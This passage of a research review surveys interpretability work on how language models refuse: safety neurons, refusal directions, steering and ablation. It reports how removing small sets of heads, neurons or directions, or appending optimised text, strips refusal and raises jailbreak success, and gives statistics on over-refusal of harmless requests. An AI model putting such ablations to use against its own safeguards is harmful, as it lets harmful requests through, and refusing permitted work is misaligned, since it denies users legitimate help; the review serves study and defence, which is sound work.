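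According to the summary, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* also compared the two methods directly and found that patching the neurons chosen by SN-Tune typically changed safety by between −10 and 30 percent of the full gain. Patching tests whether neurons are sufficient to produce safe behaviour, so this weak result does not contradict Zhao and colleagues' finding that their neurons were necessary for it.

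The disagreement over whether refusal depends on early or middle layers is partly a matter of wording. Zhao and colleagues deactivated safety neurons layer by layer, starting from the first, and refusal almost disappeared once they had covered the first 10 layers of Llama-2 or the first 16 of Llama-3. Li, Yao and colleagues had located the safety layers at 6 to 14 in Llama-2 and 6 to 12 in Llama-3. Zhao's layers include about half of the first range and all of the second, so the results are compatible with a mechanism in the middle layers.

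The reverse experiment is harder to explain. When Zhao and colleagues deactivated safety neurons from the last layer backwards, refusal broke down only after nearly all of them were gone. If the band were necessary, refusal should have failed once the band's neurons were deactivated, even with the earliest layers intact. The results would agree if most safety neurons are in the first few layers, because the band would then contain few of them. Deactivating only the neurons inside the band would be a more direct test. Gemma is also puzzling because Chen and colleagues found its safety neurons mainly in the first and last layers, which they suspect is due to its different architecture.

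### Do the rankings find real causes?

A method can select nearly the same neurons every time and still select the wrong ones. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, compared seven ways of ranking the rows of a model's weight matrices. When they ranked rows in Llama-3.1-8B by average activation, the rankings from 8 and 128 text samples matched almost perfectly, but removing the lowest-ranked 30 percent of rows destroyed the model's ability to predict text. Integrated gradients, which estimates each row's contribution to the output, gave a less stable ranking, but removing its lowest-ranked rows did far less damage.

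The team then tried to make models refuse more by removing rows that push them towards answering harmful requests. In the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, removing the rows chosen by integrated gradients or a similar method, layer-wise relevance propagation, raised refusal on prompts about hate and crime to between 82 and 95 percent. The starting rate for hate was 49 percent. When the team removed random rows instead, with the same number from each layer, the model refused only about 27 percent of these prompts. Removing the rows chosen by the average-activation method reduced refusal.

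The successful edits raised over-refusal from 30 percent to between 57 and 88 percent on a test of harmless requests that look harmful, and lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 22 to 34 points. For medical and legal prompts, the team had to remove so many rows that the model's general abilities often collapsed.

The audit didn't test the change score, so it doesn't refute the Tsinghua result. But it makes the 95 percent overlap between training runs weak evidence that the neurons cause safe behaviour, so that claim depends on the patching experiment and its controls. Eswar and colleagues also found that the two successful methods shared only 3 to 6 percent of their top-ranked rows. If nearly separate sets of rows can produce the same behaviour, a successful intervention doesn't identify a unique set of safety neurons.

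Most of the top rows in Llama-3.1-8B were in MLP blocks, and about 15 percent were in attention. Zhao and colleagues found nearly the reverse in Llama-2, but they looked for rows that support refusal, while the audit targeted rows that oppose it.

Ranking components one by one can also miss those that matter only in combination. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) search for the whole set at once by giving every attention head and MLP neuron an on-off switch and training the switches to find a small group that controls refusal. Removing 3.03 percent of the heads and 0.79 percent of the neurons from Llama-3.1-8B raised the attack success rate from 0.8 to 96.9 percent and lowered accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test from 69.7 to 64.2 percent. This is strong evidence that refusal in this model depends on a small fraction of its heads and neurons.

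The evidence that a few components are enough for refusal on their own is weaker. Yu and colleagues kept only 0.32 percent of the heads and 1.38 percent of the neurons, and the attack success rate was zero. But a model without almost all its components might produce no usable answers to anything, and the team reported only attack success rates for this reduced model. The proportions also differ from those in the removal test, so the components that were sufficient are not exactly the ones that were necessary.

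### Whether neurons are the right unit

SafeSeek tested neurons and heads separately. Removing 0.32 percent of neurons raised the attack success rate to 96.1 percent, while removing 8.89 percent of heads raised it to 60.2 percent and did more damage to general knowledge. The result for heads seems at odds with the single-head result in Llama-2, but the models differ, and SafeSeek switches off a head's output, whereas Zhou and colleagues got their largest effect by changing what the head attends to.

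Many interpretability researchers distrust neurons as a unit of analysis because they expect a single neuron to mix unrelated concepts. *Do we need sparsity afterall*, an exploratory post on the forum LessWrong, nevertheless reports small sets of neurons with large causal effects in Gemma-2-2B. Its author is less sure how general or understandable these sets are.

A safety neuron may have one clear function that isn't safety. The neurons that Chen and colleagues linked to food words and closing brackets may be examples, and safety training may work by slightly adjusting thousands of such neurons. Yang, Sondej and colleagues found something similar for toxic language in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2025). In four models, neurons that promote toxic words accounted for only 2.5 to 24 percent of the effect of direct preference optimization (DPO), and the rest came from shifts spread across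 all the MLP neurons.

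## From one refusal direction to several

Researchers can describe refusal as a direction in the residual stream without identifying which heads or neurons produce it. A developer can compute such a direction from a few dozen prompts and add or subtract it while the model runs, with no training. Teams in Shanghai and Harbin used directions this way to correct a model's refusals, while others asked whether one direction is enough.

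### Using the direction to control refusal

*SCANS* (Cao, Yang and Zhao, 2024), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, aims to reduce over-refusal. It computes a difference-in-means vector at each layer from 64 harmful and 64 harmless questions. In Llama-2 7B, vectors from layers 10 to 20 made words such as "rejected", "impossible" and "cannot" more likely, while vectors from earlier and later layers promoted unrelated fragments. SCANS therefore steers only the middle layers.

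Subtracting the vector every time would weaken refusal of harmful requests too, so SCANS first has to judge the request. It appends an agreeable opening such as "Sure" and records how the activations change between the end of the request and the end of the opening. If the change resembles the average change for harmful requests, SCANS adds the refusal vector. Otherwise it subtracts it. For Llama-2 the rule is

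new activation = activation ± 3.5 × refusal vector

The team tested two Llama-2 and two Vicuna models on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous. On average, the models refused 32.5 percent of these questions before steering and 7.8 percent after it. With Self-CD, the best competing method, which adjusts word probabilities, they refused 15.7 percent. Steering also slightly reduced refusals of XSTest's harmful questions, from 96.4 to 92.9 percent. Accuracy on MMLU dropped by less than a point in the two 13-billion-parameter models, but from 47.2 to 40.5 percent in Llama-2 7B.

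These results depend heavily on the judging step. SCANS treats a request as harmful if its similarity score reaches a threshold, which the team set at 0.75 for Llama-2 7B. Lowering it to 0.70 raised false refusals from 9 to 33 percent, and raising it to 0.80 cut refusals of harmful questions from 93.5 to 71 percent. For Vicuna-7B, the team also used different steering strengths on different test sets. This probably makes the results look better than they would in deployment, where questions don't come labeled by test set.

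Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, replaced this two-way choice with a strength that varies by request. The team, at Harbin Institute of Technology and two universities in Singapore, wanted to block harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. They also separated two things that the usual comparison mixes together, harmfulness and refusal:

rejection direction = mean(harmful, refused) − mean(harmful, answered)

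harmfulness direction = mean(harmless, answered) − mean(harmful, answered)

The first comparison holds harmfulness fixed and the second holds the model's behaviour fixed. (Despite its name, the second direction points towards harmlessness.) A request's position along each direction then sets the strength of a push, using a fitted straight line:

strength = w × position + b

AdaSteer pushes the model harder towards refusal the further a request lies towards compliance on the first direction, and harder towards answering the more harmless the request looks on the second. In Llama-3.1 8B, the average strengths for ordinary requests were 0.09 towards refusal and 0.22 towards answering. For one type of disguised request, they were 0.22 and 0.03.

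The table shows the percentage of disguised harmful requests that each model resisted, averaged over seven types of disguise.

| Model | Unmodified | Best of six other methods | AdaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 38.1 | 79.9 | 91.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.4 | 69.6 | 91.7 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 30.3 | 79.0 | 85.9 |

Over-refusal fell in Llama and Gemma but rose somewhat in Qwen, which answered 91.1 percent of harmless requests that sound alarming, down from 95.0 percent.

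AdaSteer measures two directions, rejection and harmfulness, but steers only along the rejection direction. Its formula for the push towards answering uses only the part of the harmfulness direction that lies along the rejection direction, so within a layer this push differs from the push towards refusing only in size and sign. Replacing the vector for the push towards answering with a reversed rejection vector changed the share of disguised requests resisted by less than 6 percentage points in every model. One direction may be enough to make a model refuse or answer, but deciding which to do seems to need information from more than one.

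### Is one direction enough?

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, looked for directions without choosing two groups of prompts to compare. The team, at City University of Hong Kong, Harbin Institute of Technology and Microsoft, took the aligned Llama 3.1 8B and trained it further to refuse disguised harmful requests. At each layer they fitted a formula that predicts the new activations from the old ones:

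activation after ≈ W × activation before + b

If training had changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector as it is, and b would be zero. W − I therefore describes how training changed the model's response to different inputs. The team used singular value decomposition to split W − I into perpendicular directions, ranked by the size of the change.

The largest direction predicted refusal accurately in the later layers, and removing it at layer 25 stopped the trained model from refusing. For comparison, the team extracted components directly from the trained model's activations, but these did not predict refusal.

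The smaller directions responded more to how a request was disguised than to the harm in it. One at layer 14 responded to words such as "imagine" and "hypothetical", and another to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-playing prompts. A third responded to prompts that combine an imagined scenario with a demand for a cheerful opening. When the team removed this direction, the model could no longer refuse that type of request but still refused other types. This result is hard to explain if every refusal depends only on one general direction.

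The method finds only what this round of training added. Pan and colleagues point out that it may miss abilities the model already had, such as recognising toxic content. Training on a set of known disguises may also have created the directions that track them, so other chat models may not have the same ones.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader claim about ordinary chat models. The team, at the Technical University of Munich and Google Research, found refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They adjusted a random vector step by step until adding it caused refusals and removing it prevented them while leaving answers to harmless requests almost unchanged.

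They then searched for several perpendicular vectors such that any mixture of them with non-negative weights would also control refusal. These mixtures form a cone, which for two vectors b₁ and b₂ includes 0.6b₁ + 0.8b₂ and every other direction between the two. The team found cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension grew, especially in small models.

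A cone doesn't prove there are several mechanisms. Two vectors can be perpendicular at one layer and still affect each other, because later layers mix them. When the team removed one such vector, the other became weaker in later layers. They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence, which requires that removing either direction not change how strongly the activations align with the other at any layer.

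Several directions came close to meeting this condition and still affected refusal, though each new one tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together weakened refusal further, and four of them had a larger effect than the difference-in-means direction. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not increase the effect in this way. The directions that nearly met the condition look more like separate contributions to a total that has to be high enough for the model to refuse. If they were interchangeable backups, removing one should have changed little.

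This is the strongest evidence against the single-direction account, but an optimiser can also find vectors that affect refusal even though the model doesn't normally use them. To check for this, the team searched for text that would suppress one of the independent directions when appended to a harmful prompt. With the text they found, the model answered 36 percent of the requests, but they had also optimised the text to produce answers. The experiment therefore shows that a prompt can suppress the direction, but not that suppressing it caused the answers.

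### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Arditi and colleagues had left open whether their direction represents harm, refusal or both. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to settle this by reading the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the chat format's closing tokens.

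The model's mistakes are the most informative cases, because in them the harmfulness of a request doesn't match the model's decision to refuse or answer. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model answered resembled other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, they resembled harmless requests that the model answered. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite pattern. The team, at Northeastern and Stanford universities, concludes that the end of the instruction mainly encodes harmfulness and the end of the prompt mainly encodes refusal. Arditi and colleagues took their vectors from the tokens after the instruction, so on this account their direction mostly represents refusal.

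Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone don't distinguish the two. The team therefore appended a question about whether the prompt could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

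A reader commenting on a forum post about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* pointed out that the second half of this test is ambiguous. "No" is the correct answer for a harmless request, but it is also a word of refusal. The refusal direction may leave the model's judgement unchanged, or it may simply make "No" more likely. The researchers replied that the direction may indeed work shallowly, by eliciting refusal words. The first half is more convincing, because making refusal words more likely would not produce "Certainly".

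Zhao, Huang and colleagues used this separation to build Latent Guard, a detector that reads a model's harmfulness signal directly. On persuasive prompts that had led Qwen2 to answer harmful requests, it was right 75 percent of the time, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety classifier. After the team fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, the signal stayed largely unchanged, but it no longer led the models to refuse. *HARC* (2026) proposes to fix this with a fine-tuning method that couples the harmfulness and refusal directions.

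### One control for many kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that aren't harmful, such as questions with missing information or tasks they can't perform. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in a Gemma, a Llama and a Qwen model. In Gemma, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, or an angle of about 53 to 66 degrees, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

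Adding any of the 11 directions to Gemma nevertheless had much the same effect. On a balanced set of 200 prompts, the model refused at least 92 percent of those it should refuse and at least 93 percent of the harmless ones. The similarity is less impressive because a strong enough push towards refusal leaves little room for the directions to differ. But the team at the Qatar Computing Research Institute also tried weaker pushes and found broadly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. There were exceptions, such as the direction for incomplete requests, which was much weaker in Llama and Qwen.

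The directions differed more in the wording they produced. One led the model to stress that it isn't human, another to say briefly that it didn't understand, and others to give moral or legal reasons.

However, removing any single category's direction from Gemma stopped at most 14 percent of refusals across a mixed set of prompts, while removing one direction computed from all 11 categories together stopped 81 percent.

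A small example shows how two different directions can both cause refusal. Suppose that each activation consists of three numbers, and that the model refuses when the first is high enough. The direction for harmful requests is A = (1, 1, 0) and the direction for incomplete requests is B = (1, 0, 1). The angle between them is 60 degrees, but adding either one to an activation raises the first number by 1, so both cause refusal.

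An incomplete request might have the activation (1, 0, 1). Removing direction A changes it to (0.5, −0.5, 1), which still has half of the refusal signal. Removing the average of A and B, (1, 0.5, 0.5), changes it to (0, −0.5, 0.5), which has none. Averaging strengthens what the categories share relative to what is specific to each. Arditi and colleagues drew their harmful examples from several test sets, so their vector may have worked so well partly because it was already such an average.

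Joad and colleagues found a similar structure in the features that sparse autoencoders extracted from the activations. A small set of features recurred across categories, and a larger set appeared in only one or a few. A single direction can therefore control refusal by acting on the shared features, although it does not capture how the model recognises different kinds of request and chooses its words.

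The control doesn't seem to depend on attention either. The models discussed so far are transformers, which use attention to carry information between tokens. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that a direction controls refusal in four classes of architecture, including state-space models, which carry that information without attention. A direction taken from a transformer also worked in a state-space model after the researchers rotated it to fit that model's activations.

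*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), a case study of fine-tuning, challenges a different assumption, that safety has its own subspace, or set of directions, separate from those behind useful behaviour. If safety has no separate subspace, developers can't expect to protect or change the directions behind it without also affecting usefulness. This is compatible with successful steering, because a direction can strongly affect refusal and still carry other information. Chen and colleagues' finding that safety and helpfulness share many neurons also suggests that the two are not separate.

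### Heads and neurons that write to the direction

In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) of the University of California San Diego connect the refusal direction to the components that produce it. They used 51 pairs of nearly identical prompts, one harmful and one harmless, such as requests to explain how to make a bomb and how to make a model. They computed a refusal direction at each layer from the difference in the model's activations as it wrote the two responses.

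They then scored every attention head and MLP neuron by how far its output pointed along that direction:

score = average of (output written to the stream · refusal direction)

The dot stands for the same multiplying and adding used to score requests along the single refusal direction. The team calls the highest-scoring units refusal heads and safety neurons. They used a different test to identify a third group, detection heads, which paid more attention to the word that made the prompt harmful than to its harmless replacement.

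To test whether these groups form a chain, the team silenced detection heads or safety neurons in six models and measured how much the untouched refusal heads still wrote along the direction. The amount fell sharply, while silencing random components had little effect. The team also used activation patching, replacing the detection heads' output on a harmful prompt with their output on a matching harmless prompt. In five models, this closed 20 to 35 percent of the gap between the two prompts in the refusal heads' contribution. Detection heads therefore influence refusal heads, but most of the signal must arrive by other routes.

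The team also strengthened the components permanently. They doubled the output of the top 3 percent of detection and refusal heads and, in some models, multiplied the output of the top 1 percent of safety neurons by 1.5. They then generated new adversarial prompts against each edited model. The average share of safe responses rose from 43 to about 70 percent. In Guanaco, the weakest model, it rose only from 10 to 18 percent. Accuracy on four general tests fell by an average of about 2 points.

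Over-refusal rose in five of the six models, with the largest increase in Mistral, from 31.6 to 48.3 percent. Chu and colleagues call these changes marginal, which is hard to accept for Mistral. In Llama-3, 99 percent of responses to adversarial prompts were safe when the team doubled the heads' output, but only 8 percent were safe when they quadrupled it.

Because the scoring method averages over the whole response, a neuron that helps to phrase an apology after the model has begun to refuse could score as highly as one that helped to cause the refusal. The interventions partly address this problem, though their effects vary widely by model. Silencing the top-scoring 1 percent of components cut Llama-3's safe responses to adversarial prompts from 75 to 2 percent, but Llama-2's only from 54 to 40 percent. However, Llama-3 was the only model in which patching the detection heads closed almost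 none of the gap (less than 1 percent). Its refusals clearly depend on some of these components, but apparently not on the proposed path from detection heads to refusal heads.
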